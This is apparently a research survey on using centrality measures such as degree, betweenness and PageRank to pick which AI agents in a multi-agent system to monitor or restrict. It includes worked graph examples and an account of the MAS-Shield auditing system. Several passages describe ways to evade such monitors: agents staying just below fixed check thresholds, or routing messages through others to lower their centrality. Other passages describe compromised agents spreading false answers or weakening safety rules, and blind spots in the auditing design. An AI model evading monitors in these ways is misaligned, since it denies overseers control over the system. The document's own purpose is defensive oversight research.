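# Choosing which AI agents to monitor or restrict: does the centrality measure matter when the communication graph is modular?

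## How agents are ranked by their place in a communication graph

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while they work on a task. Each agent is usually a large language model with a role, such as planner or programmer, and often has tools, such as a search engine. Agents build on one another's output, so one false or malicious message can do damage far from its source. The company or team running the agents can check what they write or limit what they may do, but few can do this for every agent. One way to choose which agents to check or limit is by centrality, a score for an agent's importance that depends only on the pattern of links in the communication graph. Social scientists developed the classic centrality measures to study human groups, starting with work by Alex Bavelas in 1948.

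Defenders monitor selectively to save tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured token use on AgentsNet, a benchmark of coordination tasks such as reaching consensus or electing a leader. The system it tested scored 0.82 without an attack. Under attack and without a guard, the system scored 0.44 and used about 39,500 tokens. PeerGuard, a defence that inspects agents at every round, raised the score to 0.84 but used 65,800 tokens. Auditing only selected points raised it to 0.82 and used 54,500 tokens.

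Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest tracking the centrality of AI nodes in networks and focusing monitoring on "the most critical nodes and connections". This leaves open which centrality measure to use. In the simplest case, an operator with $n$ agents and a budget of $k$ ranks the agents by some measure and monitors or restricts the top $k$.

### From a deployment to a graph

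A communication graph has a node for each agent and a link wherever one agent can send messages to another. *MOC* (2026), a paper on communication between language-model agents, follows the usual convention that a link from agent $i$ to agent $j$ means information flows from $i$ to $j$. A table called the adjacency matrix records the links, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if there is a link from $i$ to $j$ and 0 otherwise.

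A link in a communication graph can mean that one agent is allowed to message another or that it does so. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an auditing system that checks only the 30 per cent of agents with the highest centrality, links two agents if one can transmit to the other. *AgentBalance* (2025) links them only if a message actually passes between them. The two graphs may differ a good deal, since an agent allowed to message all the others may in practice message only two.

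Weights can add to a graph of permissions a measure of how much each link is used. The weight of a link might be the number of messages sent over it in a week, or their total length in tokens. In measures built on shortest paths, most software treats a weight as a length, so the busiest channel is counted as the longest. Analysts often invert the weights first to correct this. *Centrality in valued graphs* (Freeman, Borgatti and White, 1991) instead proposed a form of betweenness based on the flow that a network can carry.

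The nodes in *BRA-Audit* are single outputs, such as a message or a tool result, so an agent that speaks in five rounds appears at least five times. Giving each round its own nodes turns a back-and-forth conversation into a directed acyclic graph, in which no chain of links returns to its starting point. Each score belongs to an output, so the operator has to combine several scores to rank agents. *AgentBalance* and *MeterRouter* (2026), which both cover designing agent systems under a cost limit, also use acyclic graphs, but their nodes are whole agents.

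### Five centrality measures

Degree is the number of links a node has. In a directed graph the count splits in two:

$$k_i^{\text{out}} = \sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad k_i^{\text{in}} = \sum_j A_{ji}$$

Degree captures influence through direct contact. Freeman (1979), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, treats it as an index of potential communication activity. An agent with high out-degree can reach many others in one step, and an agent with high in-degree receives messages from many.

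Betweenness depends on shortest paths. If $g_{ij}$ is the number of shortest paths from $i$ to $j$, and $g_{ij}(v)$ the number of those that pass through $v$, then

$$C_B(v) = \sum_{i<j} \frac{g_{ij}(v)}{g_{ij}}$$

for all pairs that do not include $v$. Here influence means control over what passes between others, and Freeman mentions withholding and distorting information as ways to exert it. White and Borgatti (1994), in *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs*, extended the measure to one-way links, where the path from $i$ to $j$ and the path from $j$ to $i$ count separately.

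Closeness is the inverse of a node's total distance to all others, usually multiplied by $n-1$ so that a node one step from everybody scores 1:

$$C_C(v) = \frac{n-1}{\sum_j d(v,j)}$$

Freeman interprets high closeness in two ways: the node depends on few intermediaries, and a message that starts there reaches the whole network soonest. In a directed graph, the distances from a node can differ from the distances to it, so closeness has two versions. Neither version works when some agents cannot reach others, because those distances are infinite.

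Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score when the nodes that link to it also score high:

$$\lambda x_i = \sum_j A_{ji} x_j$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Influence is then something that agents acquire from their contacts. Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, show that the formula fails on many one-way graphs. A node that nobody links to scores zero and contributes nothing to the nodes after it. In an acyclic graph this leaves every node at zero, so eigenvector centrality cannot rank the agents in a pipeline of the kind that *AgentBalance* and *MeterRouter* describe. Bonacich and Lloyd's remedy is to give every node a small score of its own to pass on.

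PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, includes a similar remedy. Franceschet (2010), in *PageRank*, explains it through a surfer who follows links at random and now and then jumps to a random page. The score of a page is the share of time the surfer spends there:

$$\pi_j = \alpha \sum_i \frac{\pi_i A_{ij}}{k_i^{\text{out}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 0.85. From a node without outgoing links, the surfer jumps to any node with equal chance. PageRank treats influence as attention that each node divides among the nodes it links to. In an example of Franceschet's, a page with a single link from the most important page ranks far above a page with many links from obscure ones.

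Two small graphs with two-way links illustrate the measures. In the star, one orchestrator talks to four workers who do not talk to each other. In the chain, five agents are linked in a row. The values for degree, betweenness and closeness are Freeman's. The others follow from the formulas, with the highest eigenvector score in each graph set to 1.

| Position | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Eigenvector | PageRank |
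|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, orchestrator | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.476 |
| Star, each worker | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.131 |
| Chain, middle agent | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.239 |
| Chain, second and fourth | 2 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.246 |
| Chain, each end | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.135 |

In a star, the orchestrator ranks first on every measure, so the choice of measure does not matter. In the chain, three agents tie for first on degree, while the middle agent ranks first on betweenness, closeness and eigenvector centrality. Its two neighbours rank narrowly above it on PageRank, because each agent at the end of the chain has only one link and passes its whole score along it.

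The direction of the arrows can affect the ranking more than the choice of formula. If the five agents form a one-way pipeline, PageRank rises at every step, so the last agent ranks highest even though it only receives information and influences none of the others. To find the agents with the most power over the rest, an operator has to reverse every arrow before calculating PageRank. The first agent in the pipeline then ranks highest.

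Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, argues that the usual interpretations of centrality measures depend on assumptions about how things move through a network. He classifies flows by the routes they can take, from shortest paths only to unrestricted walks, and by how they spread. A parcel leaves its sender, gossip leaves a copy behind, and a broadcast reaches all neighbours at once. Messages between agents resemble gossip or broadcast, and an error need not take the shortest route. This is a reason for caution with betweenness and closeness, which are based on shortest paths, though a weak one in graphs so sparse that only one route exists.

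### Communities, modularity and the mixing parameter

A community is a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out that few links between groups is a poor test, because putting every node in one group leaves no links between groups at all. What counts is whether there are fewer than chance would produce. Modularity, written $Q$, makes that comparison. In the form given in *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015), for an undirected graph with $m$ links,

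$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{D_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $L_c$ is the number of links inside community $c$ and $D_c$ is the sum of its members' degrees. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside $c$ if every node kept its degree but linked at random. At $Q = 0$ the division is no better than chance. For weighted graphs, link weights replace link counts, as in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026).

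The mixing parameter $\mu$ starts from the single node. If $k_i^{\text{ext}}$ of a node's $k_i$ links leave its community, then

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{k_i^{\text{ext}}}{k_i}$$

*Benchmark graphs for testing community detection algorithms* (Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi, 2008) introduced a widely used family of artificial networks in which the experimenter sets $\mu$, the fraction of each node's links that leave its community. Above $\mu = 0.5$, nodes no longer have more neighbours inside their community than outside, so communities don't exist in the strong sense, but weaker structure can remain. For four groups of 32 nodes, *Community detection algorithms* (2009) puts the limit for this weaker structure at $\mu = 0.75$, the value that random linking would give, although chance fluctuations may hide the groups at lower values of $\mu$.

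Teams of agents tend to produce modular graphs because links cost money. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts roughly two tokens used for every token in a message, since one agent writes it and another reads it. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits how many agents can report to one colleague. Linking every pair in a group of a hundred agents would take 4,950 links. Ten teams of ten, fully linked inside and with one link between each pair of teams, need 495. Newman mentions a similar problem in parallel computing, where engineers divide tasks among processors to limit communication between them. This argument is based on design costs, and a deployment with one orchestrator linked to every agent would have a quite different graph.

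The ten teams also show that $Q$ and $\mu$ are not interchangeable. Of the 495 links, 450 are internal, which gives $Q = 0.81$. Two equal teams with the same share of internal links would have a $Q$ of only 0.41. If a single lead in each team holds all nine of its outside links, $\mu$, the average share of an agent's links that go outside its team, is 0.05. If nine members hold one each, $\mu$ rises to 0.09 while $Q$ stays the same. An operator can pick out the lead by degree alone, because it has 18 links and everyone else in the team has 9. Degree barely separates the nine bridge agents (agents whose links join different communities) from their remaining colleague, because they have 10 links each and the colleague has 9. Community-aware measures, which treat links inside and between communities differently, are meant to find such agents.

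An operator who assigned the agents to teams can use those teams as the communities. Software that looks for communities by maximising $Q$ may get them wrong. Lancichinetti and colleagues found that it tends to merge small groups into larger ones, even when few links join the small groups.

### Monitoring and restricting

A monitor reads an agent's messages or actions to detect problems, and it should detect them early. An experiment by Hammond and colleagues gives an idea of the harm delay can do. They had GPT-3.5, now an old model, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, and tested after each round whether it could still answer factual questions about the originals. Its accuracy fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

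Restricting an agent limits what it may do or send, to stop a problem from spreading. In *Three faces of node importance in network epidemiology*, Holme (2017) scores nodes separately for disease surveillance and vaccination, which correspond to monitoring and restricting. The surveillance score is the average time until an outbreak reaches the node or dies out, and the vaccination score is how much smaller the average outbreak becomes when the node is removed. The best nodes for one purpose can be poor choices for the other. For example, an agent at the end of a pipeline receives the effects of every earlier mistake, so monitoring it could reveal many problems, but only late. Restricting that agent would not protect the other agents, though it might protect the user, and *BRA-Audit* always audits the agent that produces the final result.

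Some systems both monitor and restrict agents. When an auditor in *BRA-Audit* finds unsafe content, the system may block it, clean it, isolate the affected part of the work or roll that part back. Even milder restrictions, such as taking away an agent's permission to run code or send email, are rarely covered in graph studies. *MOC* and *AgentBalance* both list tools as a property of the agent, so removing a tool leaves every link and centrality score unchanged, even if it makes the agent much safer. Graph studies usually model full isolation, as Holme does by deleting the node and all its links. Such results are best read as an upper limit on how much spread a restriction on the same agent could prevent. They also leave out the work that an isolated agent no longer does.

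Holme adds that the $k$ highest-ranking nodes are not necessarily the best set of $k$. Two agents with nearly the same neighbours may both rank high, but choosing the second adds little once the first is chosen.

### Comparing two rankings

Studies that compare centrality measures mostly report a rank correlation. Spearman's version, for rankings without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

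where $d_i$ is the difference between a node's positions in the two rankings. Kendall's version, $\tau$, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Either one equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

An operator with a budget of $k$ cares mainly about the top $k$, and for that the better number is the overlap, also called the Jaccard index:

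$$J = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two selections. It falls faster than one might expect. Two selections of ten agents that have five in common overlap by 5/15, or 0.33.

Two centrality measures can be highly correlated and still select entirely different agents. Suppose an operator can monitor ten of 1,000 agents, and two measures rank them identically except that positions 1 to 10 and positions 11 to 20 are swapped as blocks. Twenty agents each move ten positions, so the squared differences add up to 2,000. Spearman's $\rho$ is then 0.99999 and Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.9996, but the two top tens have no agents in common. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the other 980 agents, which neither measure selects.

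Bonacich and Lloyd ranked elite families of fifteenth-century Florence by marriage ties, using eigenvector centrality and their own corrected version of it. They describe the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the measures rank different families first. The Guasconi lead the Albizzi by 3.28 to 3.26 on eigenvector centrality, while the Albizzi lead by 5.15 to 5.13 on the corrected measure. The selections therefore have no overlap if one family is chosen and overlap completely if two are. Such thin margins suggest that either family would have been a reasonable choice. A low overlap shows that two measures select different agents, but finding out whether the difference matters takes a further test, such as comparing how far an error spreads under each selection.

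## A worked example: eighteen agents in three teams

This example has eighteen agents, few enough to score by hand. Team A has seven agents, teams B and C have five each, and the remaining agent, R, is a relay. Within a team, every agent exchanges messages with every other. One agent per team, the gateway, also exchanges messages with R, which is the only route between teams. All links run both ways and have equal weight.

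Team A has 21 internal links, teams B and C have 10 each, and R has three, which makes 44. Calculating modularity requires assigning every node to a community. With R in team B, 42 of the 44 links fall inside communities, a share of 0.955. The degrees in teams A, B and C add up to 43, 24 and 21, so the share expected by chance is (43² + 24² + 21²)/88² = 0.370, and $Q$ is 0.58. Moving R to another team, or giving it its own community, changes $Q$ by less than 0.02. The mixing parameter $\mu$ is only 0.06 because just three agents have links outside their community.

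### Scores and rankings

Gateway A has the highest degree, 7, with links to its six teammates and to R. The other A agents have 6 links each, the gateways of B and C have 5, their teammates have 4, and R has the fewest, with 3.

R lies on the only shortest path between any two agents from different teams, so its betweenness is the number of such pairs. Teams A and B form 7 × 5 = 35 pairs, A and C another 35, and B and C 25, for a total of 95. A's gateway lies between its six teammates and the eleven agents outside the team, so it scores 6 × 11 = 66. The gateways of B and C each lie between four teammates and thirteen outsiders, so each scores 4 × 13 = 52. All other agents score 0, since their teammates can reach each other directly.

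An agent has higher closeness when its total distance to the other agents is lower. R is one step from the three gateways and two steps from the other fourteen agents, a total of 31. Gateway A has seven agents at one step, two at two steps and eight at three, a total of 35. The total is 39 for each of the other two gateways, 46 for each remaining A agent and 52 for everyone else.

| Position | Number of agents | Degree | Betweenness | Total distance | Eigenvector | PageRank |
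|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay R | 1 | 3 | 95 | 31 | 0.179 | 0.038 |
| Gateway A | 1 | 7 | 66 | 35 | 1.000 | 0.067 |
| Gateways B and C | 2 | 5 | 52 | 39 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| Other A agents | 6 | 6 | 0 | 46 | 0.975 | 0.057 |
| Other B and C agents | 8 | 4 | 0 | 52 | 0.013 | 0.053 |

R is last by degree and first by betweenness and closeness. Bridges between groups often cause this kind of disagreement. Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi (2016), in *Centrality Measures in Networks*, simulated networks of 40 nodes and found that rankings by different measures usually correlated at 0.8 or more. The correlations fell when the networks had two groups joined by bridge nodes, and they fell most between betweenness and the other measures.

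R ranks first on closeness because no team has more than half of the agents. If team A had twelve agents instead of seven, gateway A would have a shorter total distance than R, 40 against 41. *A measure of centrality based on the network efficiency* discusses a node that joins two groups and says closeness is very unlikely to rank that node first.

Eigenvector centrality puts all seven A agents first, even though six of them have no contact outside their team. Sharkey (2018) explains why in *Localization of eigenvector centrality in networks with a cut vertex*. A cut vertex is a node whose removal splits the graph, as R's does. Each part left after removing R has its own largest eigenvalue. For a fully linked team, this is its size minus one, which gives 6 for team A and 4 for B and C. The largest eigenvalue of the whole graph is 6.03. Scores are concentrated in the part whose eigenvalue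 is closest to that of the whole graph. The average A agent scores about 55 times as high as the average agent in B or C, so eigenvector centrality here mostly reflects which team is largest. Even a small difference between the parts can have this effect. Sharkey joined two random graphs of fifty nodes, one with 6.32 links per node and the other with 5.84, and the average score in the denser one was 7.3 times as high.

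PageRank ranks the three gateways highest and R last. The random surfer's jumps land on every agent equally often, which gives the small teams a larger share of the surfer's time than their links alone would. Within each team, the gateway gains from its extra link to R. This ranking depends on the usual setting of $\alpha$ = 0.85. At $\alpha$ = 0.99 the surfer rarely jumps, PageRank comes close to degree, and the other A agents overtake the gateways of B and C, with scores of 0.065 against 0.059.

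### Removing agents to contain an error

Restricting an agent means removing it here. To compare removals, suppose that an error starts at a random remaining agent and reaches every agent still connected to it, directly or through others. The removals leave one or more components, the separate connected parts of the graph. If their sizes are $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and $N$ agents are left, an error starts in component $i$ with probability $s_i/N$ and then reaches $s_i$ agents. The mean spread is therefore

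$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^2$$

Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy (2005) introduced this model to study where to install anti-virus software in a computer network. Protected machines are "in effect removed from the graph" (Collins 2011, *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model*). *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman 2023) divides by the total number of nodes, because in its version an infection can also start at a protected node, where it stops immediately. When comparing removals of the same number of agents, the divisor doesn't affect which is best.

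With no agents removed, every error reaches all eighteen. Removing R leaves components of 7, 5 and 5 agents, so an error reaches (7² + 5² + 5²)/17 = 5.8 agents on average. Removing gateway A leaves components of 6 and 11, which raises the average to (6² + 11²)/17 = 9.2. Removing gateway B or C gives 10.9. Removing any other agent leaves the remaining seventeen connected, so an error reaches all of them.

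With a budget of one, betweenness and closeness lead to the best choice, while degree, eigenvector centrality and PageRank lead to gateway A. Betweenness works here because only one route connects the teams, so the pairs whose shortest path runs through an agent are exactly the pairs that removing it separates. The squared component sizes after the removal therefore add up to 17² minus twice the agent's betweenness. For R, this sum is 289 − 190 = 99.

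This relation fails when there are alternative paths between agents. Borgatti's *The Key Player Problem* includes a small graph in which removing the node with the highest betweenness leaves the rest connected, while removing a node with lower betweenness leaves five separate parts. In the eighteen-agent graph, adding a second relay linked to the same gateways would be enough to make the relation fail. Each relay would still have a betweenness of 47.5, but removing only one of them would not disconnect any of the remaining agents.

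With larger budgets, the selections compare as follows. Degree and eigenvector centrality give the same selections throughout, and so do betweenness and closeness.

| Budget | Degree, eigenvector | Betweenness, closeness | PageRank | Lowest possible | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 5.8 | R |
| 2 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | R and any A agent |
| 3 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | The three gateways |
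| 4 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | The three gateways and another A agent |

Choosing agents by degree does badly at every budget. With a budget of four, it removes gateway A and three of its teammates, which leaves components of 3 and 11 agents and a mean spread of 130/14 = 9.3, much worse than removing R alone. Removing gateway A already cuts off team A, so removing more of that team leaves the other component of eleven agents intact. The mean spread even rises slightly, because with fewer agents left in team A, an error is more likely to start in the larger component.

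Choosing four agents by betweenness removes R and the three gateways, which leaves components of 6, 4 and 4 agents and a mean spread of 68/14 = 4.9. Removing the best set of four, the gateways and one other agent from team A, leaves R isolated and the teams with 5, 4 and 4 agents, for a mean spread of 58/14 = 4.1. R is the best single agent to remove, but it isn't in the best set of four. Once the gateways are removed, R has no links left and can't spread anything, so removing a fourth agent from the largest team reduces the mean spread more than removing R.

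Betweenness misses this because it scores every agent in the intact graph. Most of the pairs that give the gateways their high scores are also connected through R, so removing R already separates them. Borgatti calls nodes like these gateways redundant. An operator can avoid redundant nodes by comparing whole sets of agents. There are only 3,060 ways to choose four of the eighteen agents, and a computer can check them all in an instant. The search gets hard in larger graphs. Aspnes and colleagues show that finding the best set in their model is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works on every graph. Later sections return to practical ways of choosing sets.

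PageRank selects the best set for budgets of three and four, partly because it ranks R last, but that low rank also makes its choice wrong for a budget of one. Its success at the larger budgets also depends on $\alpha$, since at $\alpha$ = 0.99 it would select gateway A and three teammates, as degree does.

The four agents selected by degree and the four selected by betweenness have only gateway A in common, an overlap of 1/7 (0.14), and the mean spread under one selection is nearly twice that under the other. The betweenness and PageRank selections share three agents, an overlap of 3/5 (0.60), and their mean spreads are much closer, at 4.9 and 4.1.

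The choice of agent also affects how much work is lost. Removing R ends all contact between the teams, as does removing all three gateways. Removing only gateway A still lets teams B and C work together, which might justify a somewhat larger spread.

### When agents reject some errors

An error reaches every agent connected to its source only in the worst case, because an agent may reject or revise misleading information instead of adopting it (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *From Local Errors to System Failures*). In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) let a false claim spread among six copies of the language model grok-4.3. A third of the neighbours that received the claim adopted it, whether each agent had two, four or five neighbours. Even when all six agents were linked to each other, only a third of those that did not start with the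 claim had adopted it by the end.

Suppose each link in the eighteen-agent graph has a one in three chance of passing an error on. The mean spread, averaged over every combination of working and failing links weighted by its probability, is 5.2 with no agent removed. Removing R lowers it to 4.3, and removing gateway A lowers it to 4.0, so the degree choice (A) is now better than the betweenness choice (R). An error that has reached one gateway gets through R to another gateway only one time in nine, so removing R prevents little spread between teams. Removing gateway A closes part of that route and also takes an agent out of the largest team, where errors spread most.

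At a chance of one in two, R is again the better choice, with 5.4 against 5.7. Which removal is better therefore depends on how readily the agents believe each other, and no centrality measure computed from the graph alone can account for that.

With a budget of four and a chance of one in three, the degree choice gives 3.4 and the betweenness choice gives 3.3, so the large difference between them has almost disappeared. The best set is still the gateways and one other A agent, at 2.7.

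DiCicco and colleagues also study contagion that starts at two nodes and spreads only to nodes with at least two infected neighbours. This might describe agents that accept a claim only after a second agent repeats it. In the eighteen-agent graph, such an error could spread throughout a team but never reach another team through R, because each gateway has only one neighbour outside its team. Removing R would achieve very little, despite its high betweenness.

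### Monitoring within one step

A simple way to compare monitoring choices is to count the agents whose errors reach a monitored agent within one step, including the monitored agents themselves. By this count, monitoring gateway A covers 8 of the 18 agents, and monitoring R covers only 4. An agent's coverage is its degree plus one, so degree is the right measure under this test when only one agent is monitored.

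The answer changes if the operator can wait longer. Counting an agent's distance to itself as zero, R's mean distance to all agents is 31/18 ≈ 1.7, and gateway A's is 35/18 ≈ 1.9. Within two steps, R covers all eighteen agents and gateway A only ten. Borgatti calls this count $m$-reach, where $m$ is the number of steps allowed. So in this graph, the best single monitor is the agent with the highest degree when $m$ = 1 and the agent with the highest closeness when $m$ = 2.

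*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence on how much time an operator has. It traced failed agent runs back to their origin and found a median of five recorded hops between the first error and its symptom, with a range of two to eight. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and someone acted on it. Two steps would often be early enough by that standard, but the hops include more than messages between agents, so they do not correspond directly to distances in the graph.

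With three monitors the conflict disappears, because the three gateways cover all eighteen agents within one step. No smaller set can, because ordinary team members are linked only to each other and to their gateway, so each team needs its own monitor. The four agents chosen by degree cover 8 agents, the same number that gateway A covers alone, because the other three cover only agents that gateway A already covers. The four chosen by betweenness cover all 18, but only because they include all three gateways. If only three are chosen by betweenness, they are R, gateway A and one other gateway, which together cover 14.

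The harm from a poor fourth choice depends on whether the operator monitors the agents or removes them. Including R in the set of four is wasteful but harmless for monitoring, but it raised the mean spread from 4.1 to 4.9 when the agents were removed.

### A star and a tree

In a star of eighteen agents, with one orchestrator and seventeen workers, the orchestrator is as clearly the first choice as in the five-agent star. Removing it isolates all the workers and lowers the mean spread to 1, whereas removing a worker leaves the other seventeen agents connected. The orchestrator also covers all eighteen agents within one step, while a worker covers only itself and the orchestrator. A second or third choice hardly matters, since the workers are interchangeable.

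Some real systems come close to this shape. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes teams in the coding tool Claude Code in which a lead agent delegates to several teammates that work in parallel. If the teammates also message each other, the graph has more links than a star, and the lead may lose some of its advantage.

Bloch and colleagues identify the trees (connected graphs without loops) in which degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality never contradict each other. In these trees, all agents at the same distance from the root have the same number of links, agents further from the root never have more links than those nearer to it, and all branches end at the same distance from the root. A star meets these conditions, as does a chain with an odd number of agents. The result does not cover PageRank, which disagreed with the other measures in the five-agent chain.

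A common hierarchy, in which an orchestrator oversees three leads with five workers each (nineteen agents), does not meet the conditions. Each lead has six links and the orchestrator has three, so degree ranks the leads first. The orchestrator lies on the path between every pair of agents from different branches, which is 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 pairs. A lead lies on the path between each of its five workers and the thirteen agents outside its branch (65 pairs), and between its own workers (10 pairs), which makes 75. Betweenness therefore ranks the orchestrator first. With seven leads, the orchestrator would have seven links to each lead's six, and both measures would rank it first.

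The mean spread after removal depends on the budget:

| Budget | Degree choice | Mean spread | Betweenness choice | Mean spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One lead | 9.7 | Orchestrator | 6.0 |
| 2 | Two leads | 3.5 | Orchestrator and one lead | 4.5 |
| 3 | Three leads | 1.0 | Orchestrator and two leads | 2.9 |
| 4 | Orchestrator and three leads | 1.0 | Orchestrator and three leads | 1.0 |

In the tree, betweenness gives the better result with a budget of one, and degree does with two or three. With a budget of four, betweenness, degree, closeness, eigenvector centrality and PageRank all select the same agents. Whether the measures disagree, and which works better when they do, depends on both the graph and the budget. In the tree, they disagree only about the order of the four agents that they all rank highest. In the eighteen-agent graph, they also disagree about which agents rank highest,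 because degree ranks the ordinary members of the largest team above the gateways of the smaller teams. Raising the budget from one to four in that graph did not improve the choice made by degree.

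## MAS-Shield: an auditing system that picks agents by centrality

Published work on overseeing the most central AI agents is mostly advice. Few systems do it, and no company appears to have described using centrality to choose which of its deployed agents to oversee. MAS-Shield is the clearest example of a system that researchers have built this way and tested with language models.

### Proposals to watch central agents

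Besides tracking centrality, Hammond and colleagues want stronger security for the AI systems that many others depend on. They expect many agents to run on a few companies' models and to share those models' flaws. A communication graph does not show this dependence, because two agents can run on the same model without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues also mention that the power lines most likely to bring down a grid are not necessarily the largest or most heavily loaded. Similarly, the busiest agent may not be the most critical.

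*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes supervised markets in which AI agents trade services. The market operator would track all interactions "to identify critical nodes". To find agents with too much power, the paper suggests starting from methods for measuring power in human social networks and adding what is known about each agent's tools and resources. It does not name a centrality measure. It warns that advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed threshold that triggers a check, and recommends hidden, changing criteria. A fixed centrality cut-off is open to the same evasion, because an agent can lower its degree by sending its messages through another agent.

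*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) does name a measure, betweenness. In its hypothetical customer-service system of 45 agents, requests loop between departments, and three separate monitoring systems all miss the pattern. A shared monitoring platform would catch it, partly by flagging agents with high betweenness as bottlenecks.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model people who learn from each other and from AI systems. They conclude that regulation should "target the most central nodes in the information network". In their model, people have lasting influence if influential people pay attention to them, so lasting influence is a form of eigenvector centrality. One proposal therefore implies using betweenness and another eigenvector centrality, and these measures selected different agents in the eighteen-agent example.

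Experiments with language models support the idea that position matters. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) placed one compromised agent among six. Averaged over all models and conditions, the attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time from the centre of a star, 24 per cent from its edge and 33 per cent in a fully linked group. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents agreed on a shared word, and a committed minority then tried to replace it. A minority of hubs (the agents with the highest degree) never had to be larger than a minority of random agents to succeed. Neither result helps much in choosing a measure, because all the usual measures rank the centre of a star first and the second experiment defined hubs by degree alone.

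Degree may also be less useful when a graph has no strong hubs. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) compared placing the most capable agents at high-degree positions with placing them at the edge of the network. The advantage of high-degree placement grew from 1.5 with eight agents to 10.6 with fifty. In clustered small-world graphs, where hubs are weak, it was 2.2 with sixteen agents and −2.9 with thirty-two, though according to the paper the negative value could be noise. The experiment measured task performance, so it is only indirect evidence about oversight.

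*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) compared two centrality measures on the same network of agents, which played people affected by an AI system and listed its risks. Ranking the risks by the agents' degree gave the best overall quality, while ranking by betweenness brought out more novel risks because it favoured agents that connected different groups. The choice of measure changed the result, but the task was to rank ideas rather than catch errors.

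### How MAS-Shield selects and checks agents

MAS-Shield, by Wang and colleagues, gives each agent $i$ the sum of three normalised centrality measures:

$$S(i) = \frac{D(i)}{n-1} + \frac{B(i)}{(n-1)(n-2)} + \bar{C}(i)$$

Here $D$ is degree, $B$ is betweenness with each pair of agents counted in both directions, and $\bar{C}$ is normalised closeness. The system audits the highest-scoring agents, up to a share $\tau$ of all agents ($\tau = 0.3$ in the experiments). It can recalculate the scores after each round if the communication pattern changes.

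For each selected agent, MAS-Shield draws a few small models at random from a pool of auditors. These "sentries" only judge whether the agent's output may pass, which takes far fewer tokens than writing an assessment. If they all approve the output, it goes through. Otherwise, a panel of larger models examines it and decides by majority vote.

Requiring unanimity protects against compromised auditors, which Wang and colleagues assume make up less than a third of the pool. If 30 per cent of the auditors in a large pool are compromised, the chance that four random sentries all belong to the attacker is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent. However, requiring unanimity also causes false alarms. In tests without an attack, the sentries alone wrongly flagged 10.9 to 12.7 per cent of cases, depending on the graph. Adding the panel cut this to 1.9 to 3.1 per cent.

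If a selected agent's output is sound, MAS-Shield skips the agents that contributed to it and moves on to the next selected agent. If the output contains an error, the system traces the incoming messages upstream and checks each sender until it reaches the previous selected agent or the original task. An audit can therefore expose a compromised agent with a low centrality score if its error has reached an agent with a high score.

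Skipping the upstream agents saves money but assumes that if an agent's output is sound, the agents upstream of it are sound too. That is risky in a team whose members all communicate with each other, because the gateway might reject a teammate's false claim while the other agents accept it. An audit of the gateway would then find nothing wrong.

The paper's pseudocode differs from this description in two ways. It selects every agent whose score is at or above the $\tau$ quantile, which for $\tau$ = 0.3 means the top 70 per cent instead of the top 30. It also marks agents downstream of an error for a new audit, whereas the text describes tracing upstream. These may be misprints. But if the experiments followed the pseudocode, MAS-Shield audited most of the agents, and it would be unsurprising that it did nearly as well as auditing all of them.

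### What the experiments measured

The main experiments used six workers, one of them compromised, and six auditors, three of which served as sentries for each check. The workers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. They formed a chain, a cycle, a star, a tree or a complete graph, in which every agent is linked to every other. They answered questions on common sense, academic subjects, school mathematics and simple facts. The compromised agent tried to spread false answers, distract the others from their task, introduce prejudice or weaken their safety rules.

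Wang and colleagues report that the attacks lowered accuracy by 21.4 percentage points on average and that MAS-Shield restored 19.8 of them, or 92.5 per cent. Without an attack, MAS-Shield added 13.9 per cent to the running time, compared with 48.0 per cent for a defence in which agents vote on every answer. During attacks, MAS-Shield added 25.6 per cent and the voting defence added 46.7 per cent.

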